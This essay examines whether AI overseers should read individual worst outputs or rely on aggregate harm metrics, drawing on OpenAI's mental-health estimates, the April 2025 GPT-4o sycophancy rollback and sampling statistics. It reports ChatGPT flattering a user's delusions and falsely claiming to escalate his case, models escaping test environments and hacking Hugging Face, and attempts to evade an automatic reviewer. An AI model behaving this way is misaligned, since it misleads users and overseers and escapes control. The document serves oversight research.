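# Should people who oversee AI systems see the worst outputs or rely on aggregate metrics?

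## What overseers of AI systems see, and through whom

Companies that run AI systems employ overseers to judge whether those systems are safe enough to release. Some overseers are safety staff, often contractors, who test, review or investigate a system's behaviour. Others are decision-makers, meaning executives, board members or officials who can release, restrict or withdraw a system. All of them need to know what the system does when it behaves badly, and they can learn this in two broad ways. One is immersion, which means reading, viewing or provoking individual outputs themselves. The other is distance, which means judging the system through counts, rates, scores or summaries that other people made.

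Suppose a new version of a chatbot is due out on Thursday, and a dashboard shows that 0.1% of its outputs break a rule. That figure is an aggregate metric, one number that summarises many outputs. Each output also has a transcript, the full record of a conversation with an AI system or of an AI agent's actions. Someone has to decide whether to read any of the transcripts or rely on the metric alone.

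Nobody can read every rule-breaking answer from a large AI system. More than 900 million people use OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026). If each of them received one answer in a week and 0.1% of those answers broke the rules, there would be 900,000 rule-breaking answers. At a minute each, reading them would fill a forty-hour week for 375 people. Overseers of a system that size therefore have to judge some of its answers without reading them. The open questions are how much to read and which overseers should do the reading.

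### From the user's screen to the boardroom

Several people and programs usually stand between a harmful conversation and a decision-maker, and each passes on less than it received. In May 2025, over nearly a month, ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world lay in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the transcript with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). The transcript runs to more than a million words, longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. Suppose a company had to report a conversation like this to its board.

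The user can see the whole conversation and also knows things that no transcript records, such as whether he slept, whom he told, and what he did after he closed the laptop. The company starts with none of this information.

Next, a classifier, a program that sorts material into categories, scores each message. OpenAI describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time. Messages that score above a threshold go into a flagged queue, which holds outputs that software or users have marked for human review. Messages below the threshold drop out at this stage, and no reviewer looks at them. OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier had rated it as less severe than it was. Long conversations are harder to classify because a single message may look harmless when the pattern across the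 conversation does not, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

Software also finds only what a company has set it to find. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, OpenAI's investigators were at first looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. An early sign of that trouble reached its leaders through emails from users. Brooks's case is different, because Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools do repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him, though flags protect users only if someone acts on them.

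A reviewer then reads the flagged messages and some of the surrounding text, and chooses a label: breaks the rule, needs a closer look, or harmless. Reading a million-word transcript in full would take about 67 hours at 250 words a minute, which is too long for a reviewer with a queue to clear. The label doesn't record the conversation's tone, its slow build-up, or any doubt she had while choosing.

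When a team counts the labels, a month of delusion and one crude joke can each add one to the same total. The team must also decide what to divide by. Brooks's transcript can be counted as one user, a handful of conversations, or a great many messages, most of which might pass inspection, and each choice gives a different rate for the same harm.

The report that follows turns the count into a rate and often compares that rate with an older model's. OpenAI's public figures give an idea of what such a report contains. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that OpenAI's work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. For a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These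 figures are useful to a decision-maker. But if the 52% is a relative gain, safe responses could have risen from 40% to 61% or from 60% to 91%, and a reader who sees only the gain cannot tell which describes the model about to ship.

The decision-maker comes last and sees the number beside a launch date and many other numbers. One of these may be the result of an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users given a new version with that of the rest. By this stage, the means of questioning a figure may also be gone. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of suicidal intent, as the newsletter Platformer reported. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an Observer investigation, reports that the outside experts on OpenAI's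 wellbeing council do not know how the company arrived at the 560,000. OpenAI has also not disclosed how it defines delusions or detects them in conversations. If its chosen advisers cannot check how the number was produced, a board member with twenty minutes for the item is unlikely to be able to.

Decision-makers sometimes fail to act on a problem even when the people who saw it describe it to them in words, so compression does not explain every loss. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about weak security in model testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. The company says that it is committed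 to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report. More detail on a dashboard would not obviously have changed the outcome, because the executives had already received the warning and were working to a deadline.

### Who does the reading at OpenAI

In one of its published accounts of how conversations reach human reviewers, OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviewed the chats of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts, and OpenAI might tell the police if reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police at the time, citing privacy.

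The April 2026 account describes more stages. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation. Trained reviewers then assess it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and can dismiss the case, act on a policy breach or escalate. A limited subset of cases gets a deeper investigation against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If the risk to others looks imminent and credible, OpenAI notifies law enforcement. OpenAI says it keeps people in the process because software can pick up a signal of concern without capturing intent or nuance. This reason supports immersion, although the company relies on distance for nearly everything else.

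It is harder to tell how well the route works, and the limited reporting on it is unfavorable. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has millions of ChatGPT messages to review and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. A woman the story calls Sarah used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. The delay matters as much as the size of the team, because a reviewer who reaches a chat after it has ended can ban the account but cannot change how the chat went.

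Sometimes people read an AI system's chats in time to act, and the outcome then depends on what they decide. AInauten's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* summarises one such case. OpenAI's tools flagged a suspect's chats about gun violence, and the company considered reporting them to the police but decided against it. The flagging and review worked in the sense that people at OpenAI knew about the chats.

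Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's chats, but OpenAI says it may also notify them when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report that found these alerts failing. A user who tries to start a review himself may be told falsely that one is under way. When Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to hear about his case, the chatbot replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Adler counts this among a string of false promises.

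A much larger group reads ordinary chats. Cox reported in September 2026 that hundreds of contractors read real users' prompts, sometimes in whole conversations, and rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies, under what OpenAI's internal documents call Project Lily. Part of their work is to reduce the chatbot's sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with a user at the expense of truth or the user's own good. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it admits that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic, a rival company, confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

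Project Lily exists to improve answers, not to find dangerous ones, and a contractor who scores replies all day passes scores upward much as a classifier does. Still, if both accounts are right, OpenAI has hundreds of people reading ordinary chats and very few reading the worst ones. A company could have good reasons for that split, since ordinary chats are most of what the product does. But it means the number of human readers at a company is a poor guide to how much of the worst material anyone there has read.

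OpenAI also studies its users with little need to read their conversations one at a time. To research emotional use of ChatGPT, it ran a large-scale observational study of usage patterns and a controlled study of effects on users. It found that the effects varied with how people used the model and with their personal circumstances, which could not be learned from any single transcript.

### Two kinds of worst output

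People who argue about whether overseers should look at the worst outputs often have different outputs in mind. Some mean outputs that distress whoever reads them, such as descriptions of child abuse, gore, self-harm or hatred, while others mean behaviour that is dangerous but dull to read.

Distressing material is the older problem, and it is best known to content moderators, who are paid to review material posted online and decide whether it breaks the rules. AI companies began using the same kind of labour early on. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health* recounts a TIME investigation of Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers read toxic text so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. Some of them earned as little as $2 an hour.

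Research on such work often uses three clinical terms. An intrusive memory is an unwanted, involuntary image or thought of something a person has seen. Secondary traumatic stress refers to trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a diagnosis that can follow repeated exposure at work to the details of traumatic events. A person can have intrusive memories for a week without being close to a diagnosis. Separate studies examine how many moderators become ill.

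Dangerous but dull behaviour shows up mostly in the logs of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. Such a log may hold thousands of lines of file names and error messages, and the important line may show the agent trying a password that nobody gave it. Reading these logs carries no clear risk of trauma, but it is tiring, and a tired reader can miss that line. A summary can leave it out just as easily. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, pointed out that the technical report OpenAI published afterwards quoted almost none of the model's reasoning word for word, whereas the outside evaluator METR did quote it.

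The division is rough. Each message in a sycophantic conversation, like those that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025, can be pleasant to read even when the conversation seriously harms a vulnerable user. The division still matters for policy, because a rule that shields staff from outputs to prevent trauma does little for people who read agents' logs, and executives cannot cite the risk of trauma as a reason not to read those logs.

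### The case for each way of looking

Advocates of immersion hold that the chain drops what an overseer most needs to know, which is how a failure unfolds and how bad it is for the person affected. Someone who reads transcripts can notice a problem that has no category yet, and so can someone who red-teams a system, which means acting as an adversary to try to draw harmful outputs from it.

Advocates of aggregate metrics start from the base rate, which is how common something is among all outputs or users. An overseer can't tell from twenty terrible transcripts whether there are twenty such cases or two million, and a vivid case may push them toward the wrong problem. Metrics can also cover a system with more outputs than any team could read, and they spare people from material that may injure them.

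## What aggregate metrics capture and what they leave out

The aggregate metric overseers see most often is a harm rate. To calculate one, a team defines a category of harm, identifies the conversations that fit it, counts them, and divides by a total. The team identifies the conversations either by having people label a random sample or by running a classifier over all of them. Each step can go wrong in a different way.

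### From a definition to a percentage

OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the features of sensitive conversations and to what good and bad replies look like. Its mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania as well as milder signals such as an isolated delusion, but the rate it published is for psychosis and mania only. A labeller could reasonably count Allan Brooks's month of delusion in that rate or leave it out, and if many users are like him, the rate depends heavily on that choice.

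Experts who share a definition still disagree about individual cases. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose between two verdicts at random. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that three psychiatrists often disagreed when rating 360 AI responses to invented prompts, especially where users were suicidal or at risk of self-harm. The researchers attributed the disagreement to clinical training, because some approaches put safety first while others put more weight on keeping the person engaged. Averaging the scores produced a result that matched nobody's idea of a good response. More than 100 psychiatrists at a conference then split almost evenly on the same kind of question. A rate of "unsafe" replies therefore depends partly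 on which experts the company hired to label them.

An aggregate metric also depends on which conversations it covers. OpenAI publishes some figures from real traffic and others from tests it builds from deliberately hard cases, and it warns that error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary use. Its October 2025 model scored 92% on more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations, but the remaining 8% does not measure how often distressed users got bad replies.

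A rate also depends on its denominator. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania was 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference for the same problem. The company's two figures for suicide are harder to compare because the definition changes along with the denominator. The 0.15% of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages covers explicit or implicit signs.

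### How many transcripts a rare harm requires

Suppose an overseer distrusts the dashboard and reads 1,000 random transcripts instead. If the harm she is worried about occurs in a share p of all transcripts, the chance that a random sample of n transcripts contains no cases is (1 − p)^n. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, the chance that she finds no cases is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%.

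An overseer who reviews a thousand outputs and finds no failures can still put an upper bound on the failure rate, because she would probably have seen a failure if the rate were high. To find the highest plausible rate, p, she sets the chance of seeing no failures in n outputs at 5%, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a complication.

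For 1,000 clean transcripts, the upper bound is 0.3%, which is 2.7 million people on a service with 900 million weekly users. By the same rule, she must read 3/p transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one case, or 30,000 for the one-in-10,000 harm. At five minutes each, they would take her 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and she could expect to find about three cases.

Measuring how often a rare harm occurs takes far more reading than finding one case. The uncertainty in a count is roughly its square root, so a reader needs around 100 cases to get within about 20% of the true rate. If the harm occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, finding 100 cases takes about a million transcripts, so casual reading can't measure the rate, however attentive the reader is.

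The bound also depends on how the transcripts are chosen and read. They must be a random draw, not a queue of flagged ones, and they must be independent of one another. A thousand messages from one conversation are closer to one observation than to a thousand. The reader must recognise the harm when she sees it. If she misses half the harmful transcripts she reads, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells people who review drug trials to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. Even when these conditions hold, 3/n is only an upper limit on the rate. Drug-safety staff use it to assign a frequency to side effects that no trial picked up, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an effect look more common than it is.

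The same arithmetic applies to AI companies' own tests. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied a small language model with extra training in writing code that compares secret tokens safely. The model fails when it writes a plain comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures, with or without the extra training. By the rule of three, the failure rate of either version could still be as high as 0.15%, so a tester could not tell whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had. The paper also cites OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a 0.0% share for attempts to get around an automatic reviewer. A decision-maker can't interpret that figure without knowing how many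 cases it is based on.

How rare a harm looks also depends on how many times testers repeat each request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When each model answered once, with randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%, though harmful answers could still be a tiny share of the total. A company that tested each request only once would have called the two models equally safe.

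Researchers can estimate the rate of rare failures with fewer samples than brute force requires. Angell and colleagues altered each model so that it misbehaved more often, then sampled from the altered version. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so an answer that the altered model is 100 times as likely to give counts for a hundredth. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. Reichherzer and colleagues also made failures more common and then worked back to the original rate. Their estimates were within a factor of three of the reference rate in 37 of 41 tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such a forecast is crude, but it is much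 more informative than a sample that contains no failures. All of these methods need a person or program that can tell a failure from a success, so they help only with harms that somebody has already defined.

### When most of the flags are false

A company that cannot read a million conversations can run a classifier over them. Suppose 700 of the million are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

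| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Harmless | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| Total | 10,623 | 989,377 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 6% of flagged conversations are true positives, so reviewers will dismiss roughly 16 for each one that matters. A dashboard that counted flags would put the harm rate at 1.06%, fifteen times the true rate of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its October 2025 post that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

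The problem gets worse as the harm gets rarer. *The First Positive* (2022) gives the example of a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. Every positive result is real if the test never raises a false alarm, but only 4.9% are real if it raises one for every 13,000 healthy people. A laboratory that had tested 13,000 healthy people without a false alarm could not tell which was true, because by the rule of three the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 in 13,000.

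A team that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged rate, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that is (1.0623% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which gives a harm rate of 0.07%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the team believes that rate is 0.95% instead of 1%, the same flags give a harm rate of 0.13%, nearly double. If it believes the rate is 1.05%, they give 0.014%.

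The 70 missed conversations are a separate problem. They make up about 1 in 14,000 unflagged conversations, so someone would have to read about 42,000 unflagged transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. People who see only the queue may never learn that these cases exist, and may also think harm is more common than it is.

### What OpenAI's 0.07% stands for

The 700 harmful conversations in that example match OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, though the classifier's error rates are invented. A rate of 0.07%, or about one user in 1,400, sounds far smaller than the 560,000 people it represented in 2025.

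According to Khaleej Times, OpenAI's safety systems team analysed a statistical sample of conversations after the company released GPT-5 in August 2025. In its post, OpenAI describes the taxonomies and says that outside experts reviewed its definitions, but it gives no sample size, false-alarm rate or margin of error for the estimate. Without these details, readers can't judge how precise the estimate is. If the team had sampled 10,000 users and found seven cases, sampling error alone would leave a range from about 225,000 people to more than a million. A sample of a million users would narrow that to roughly 520,000–600,000, and classification errors would then be the bigger concern. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that later measurements may not be directly comparable.

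The sampled conversations took place after the release of GPT-5, which validated users less than its predecessor did and pushed back against delusions, so they cannot show how many people were in trouble that spring, when Brooks was. The estimate also does not show how many of the 560,000 were unwell because of ChatGPT, since some people have psychosis or mania in any given week without using a chatbot.

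Mental health professionals told reporters that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5–15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Both figures could be right, since that range is the share of people who are vulnerable and OpenAI's 0.07% is the share who showed signs in one week. The number affected over a year is probably larger than the weekly figure, because the group is unlikely to consist of the same people every week.

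OpenAI gave no new rate in two later posts on the subject. It reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rate had stayed at 0.07%, the number of people showing signs would have grown by 70,000 to 630,000, but a board member who saw only the rate would have seen no change.

### Harms with no name, and harms with no single moment

The arithmetic so far assumes that somebody has identified the harm. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. Before then, a model could pass every baseline test and still do badly in either of the new categories. A dashboard has no row for a harm that nobody has thought of, so a decision-maker can't tell from the dashboard that anything is missing.

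Companies can search indirectly for failures they haven't yet named. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, started from ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and had AI models read them to work out why. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the chatbot ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue, which would have been harmless if made once. The method is clever but seems poorly suited to finding sycophancy, because a user with a flattering delusion may be delighted for weeks.

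A rate also gives every case the same weight. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each break the rules in 10 of 100,000 conversations, a rate of 0.01%. The first version's ten cases are all crude jokes, while the second's are nine crude jokes and one set of instructions for suicide. Severity scores help, such as the 0 to 7 scores that Sheahan's AI judges gave each problem, but averaging them hides most of the difference again. If a joke scores 1 and the instructions score 7, the averages are 1.0 and 1.6. A count of cases at each severity level would preserve that difference.

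Sequence is harder to preserve in a metric. A team that only counts bad messages will miss a harm that shows only in the pattern across them, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) adds that the early signs may have come up in a different conversation. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about earlier safety-relevant context, and it tests ChatGPT on long conversations and on several conversations together. Metrics can therefore account for sequence, but only after someone notices that it matters.

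Averages over all users also hide which users are most at risk. A weekly rate gives equal weight to someone who used ChatGPT heavily and someone who used it briefly. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

### When the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen to a harm rate without any dishonesty. In the earlier example of a million conversations, a manager might promise to cut the number of flags. The team then raises the classifier's threshold, so that detection falls from 90% to 60% and false alarms fall from 1% to 0.1%. The queue shrinks by 87%, from 10,623 conversations to 1,419, but the classifier now misses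 280 of the 700 harmful conversations, up from 70. The team may have had a good reason for the change, since about 30% of the conversations in the shorter queue are actually harmful. On a chart of flags, though, the change would look like a large gain in safety.

Training can have a similar effect on the model itself. OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to teach ChatGPT how to respond and to track how well it responds. Between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, bad replies on the hard mental health test fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 94% on the test and about 80% in traffic. For suicide and self-harm, they were close, at 61% on the test and 65% in traffic. Gaps like the first two would be expected if training had fitted the tests better than it fitted the users. But the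 hard cases may also have had more room to improve, and outsiders can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

Measures of popularity are a more familiar example. OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, and by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. When OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that month, it trusted its metrics over testers who thought the model seemed off. The update's training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. A user's approval is decent evidence that an answer was useful until the model learns in training that flattery also wins approval. The pressure to increase use continued after OpenAI released the safer GPT-5. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of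 the year. Sheahan appears to have had this danger in mind, and used changes in users' mood to choose which conversations to examine but not as a target for optimisation.

### Formulas, experts and undefined outcomes

Metrics can mislead in many ways, but research in psychology gives overseers reason to hesitate before trusting an experienced reader instead. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people: having an expert weigh the information in their head, and putting it into a fixed formula. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* later reviewed 136 studies and found that the formula was almost always as good or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formula's average advantage at about 10% and found it substantially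 ahead in 33–47% of studies, depending on the analysis. The advantage is modest, but a formula is also easy to apply to a very large number of cases.

Meeting a person can make someone's predictions worse, even when they already have a good statistical predictor. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had 76 students each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for one semester. The interviewers knew the student's earlier average, and the experimenters had told them it was the best single predictor. Most of them also predicted the grades of a second student they had not met. Their predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.31 for the students they interviewed and 0.61 for those they had not met. Repeating the earlier average for the interviewed students would have given a correlation of 0.65.

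Dana and colleagues offer two explanations. One is dilution, in which irrelevant detail draws attention away from the one fact that matters. The other is sensemaking, people's ability to build a coherent story from almost anything. To test the second, they had some interviewees switch halfway through to answering yes or no by a rule based on the first letters of the last two words in each question. The interviewers did not notice, and they rated the information they got as highly as other interviewers did (3.31 out of 4, against 3.00 for those who got honest yes-or-no answers). The finding that interviews reduce accuracy is less secure than this one. There were only seven sets of grades to predict, and in a second study, where participants watched an interview instead of conducting one, the interview made almost no difference to accuracy. The loss was still there when the researchers pooled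 the two studies.

These results carry over fairly well to AI oversight when the outcome is defined and recorded. For example, an overseer may need to know which of two versions gives more bad replies to suicidal users, when clinicians have already labelled a few thousand replies from each. She is like the student who knows the earlier grades, and reading twenty haphazardly picked transcripts is like holding the interview. She would feel better informed after reading them, but might well compare the versions less accurately.

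A formula can't be compared with an expert until someone has defined the outcome they are predicting. Researchers need past cases with known outcomes to set the formula's weights, and they need known outcomes again to score the expert against it. Dana and colleagues could use grades as the outcome. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was not recording which conversations fed a delusion, so nobody could have fitted a formula or run Meehl's comparison between the formula and a human reader. Even a harm that has a name may be only partly defined, as the psychiatrists' disagreements over suicidal users suggest.

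Sensemaking doesn't need a defined outcome, however, which should worry anyone who reads transcripts to look for new harms. The students' predictions could be checked against grades, but a reader who thinks she has found a new kind of harm has no such check and may be seeing a pattern in noise. Her best course is to treat the pattern as a proposed category, write down a definition, and have other people apply it to a random sample, using the rule of three to choose the sample size.

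Dana and colleagues themselves raise another argument for reading outputs. Meehl used the term "broken leg" for a rare fact that ought to override a formula. For example, a formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but he probably won't if he has just broken his leg. Meehl argued that if experts were good at spotting such facts, they would beat the formulas overall, and they don't. Dana and colleagues point out that this argument treats all errors as equally bad. Someone who cares most about avoiding one grave kind of mistake could benefit from interviews even while making more small mistakes. Errors in deciding whether to release an AI system are often unequal in this way, because overlooking a new way for a chatbot to harm suicidal users does far more harm than investigating several false leads. Dana and colleagues doubt that interviewers can spot these rare facts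 without raising many false alarms. But they studied students guessing grades, and their doubt may not apply to trained staff reading transcripts.

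## Problems found by reading and talking to the system

Trained staff who talk to a chatbot sometimes notice a problem that the metrics miss. In the best-documented case, from April 2025, a team at OpenAI thought that a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, felt wrong, but the company released it anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes four kinds of check that a new version of the model had to pass before it reached all users. Offline evaluations scored it on test questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. A/B tests compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers, and their patterns of use. In the fourth check, which staff called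 a "vibe check", experienced designers of the model's behaviour spent a long time talking to each new version.

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety and tested them on some users. Employees called the winning version HH. Four employees told the New York Times (in an investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times) that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

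Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results because some testers had a bad feeling about it. It launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it.

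The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained about the flattery right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

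That previous version, GG, dated from late March and drew milder publicity, but it had much the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI still went back to GG to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Allan Brooks's delusion began in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH.

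OpenAI traced HH's flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. During training, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the highly rated ones. HH's training included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because it judged HH partly by the same kind of ratings that had contributed to the flattery.

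The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That seems right about HH, but turning it into a general rule is harder than it looks.

It is unclear what the testers objected to. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy internally and a vaguer complaint reached the people who made the decision. A decision-maker could reasonably treat "the tone has changed" as a matter of taste, but could check a complaint that the model agrees with users who are wrong.

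In April 2025 nobody could check it quickly, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process. Its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. With a similar one, OpenAI could have put the same few hundred questions to HH and to older versions and compared the results. The HH case is therefore good evidence that testers can notice a problem nobody is measuring, but much weaker evidence that decision-makers should trust testers over a metric that does measure the problem.

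Neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions any objection from testers before GG's release in March. Either testers did object and the company overruled them twice in two months, or the vibe check missed the sycophancy of a model that went on to serve hundreds of millions of people.

The A/B test may also have been accurate. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wondered whether the new model might have been a far better assistant for most purposes and useless only for personal reflection and debate. If so, the test result was correct for the average user but did not show that HH could hurt some people.

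OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, a trial phase for volunteers. Blocking launches on qualitative evidence gives testers more power, while sycophancy tests reduce the company's need to rely on their impressions.

### The emails of March 2025

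The month before, in March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received an influx of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails brought the new behaviour to OpenAI's attention.

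The investigations team could not have been the first to warn of the problem, because it was not yet searching for signs of distress. Satisfaction metrics would probably have been misleading, since many people who wrote in seem to have been delighted with ChatGPT.

The emails showed that the behaviour existed but not how common it was. People who write to a chief executive about the mysteries of the universe are an unusual sample, and the head of a famous company presumably gets strange letters whatever its products do. These emails were informative because many arrived at about the same time and described much the same experience. The natural next step was to search a random sample of conversations for that experience. OpenAI's published estimate of psychosis and mania came from conversations after August, five months after the emails. In between, the company had to decide whether to release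 HH, and neither the Times nor OpenAI's post-mortem describes anyone mentioning the emails during that decision.

OpenAI's staff had found a related danger by questioning a model themselves in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The company was letting outside developers use its language model, including the maker of Replika, an app for creating AI companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and some colleagues thought it risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually parted ways. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

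Someone at OpenAI had learned of the danger five years early by talking to the model, but nobody set up a routine search for it. By the spring of 2025 the company had hired thousands of people who had not been part of that debate.

### Adler's reading of the Brooks transcript

Steven Adler published his analysis of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT in October 2025. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation took 300 hours. By reading it, Adler found things that no metric was set up to catch.

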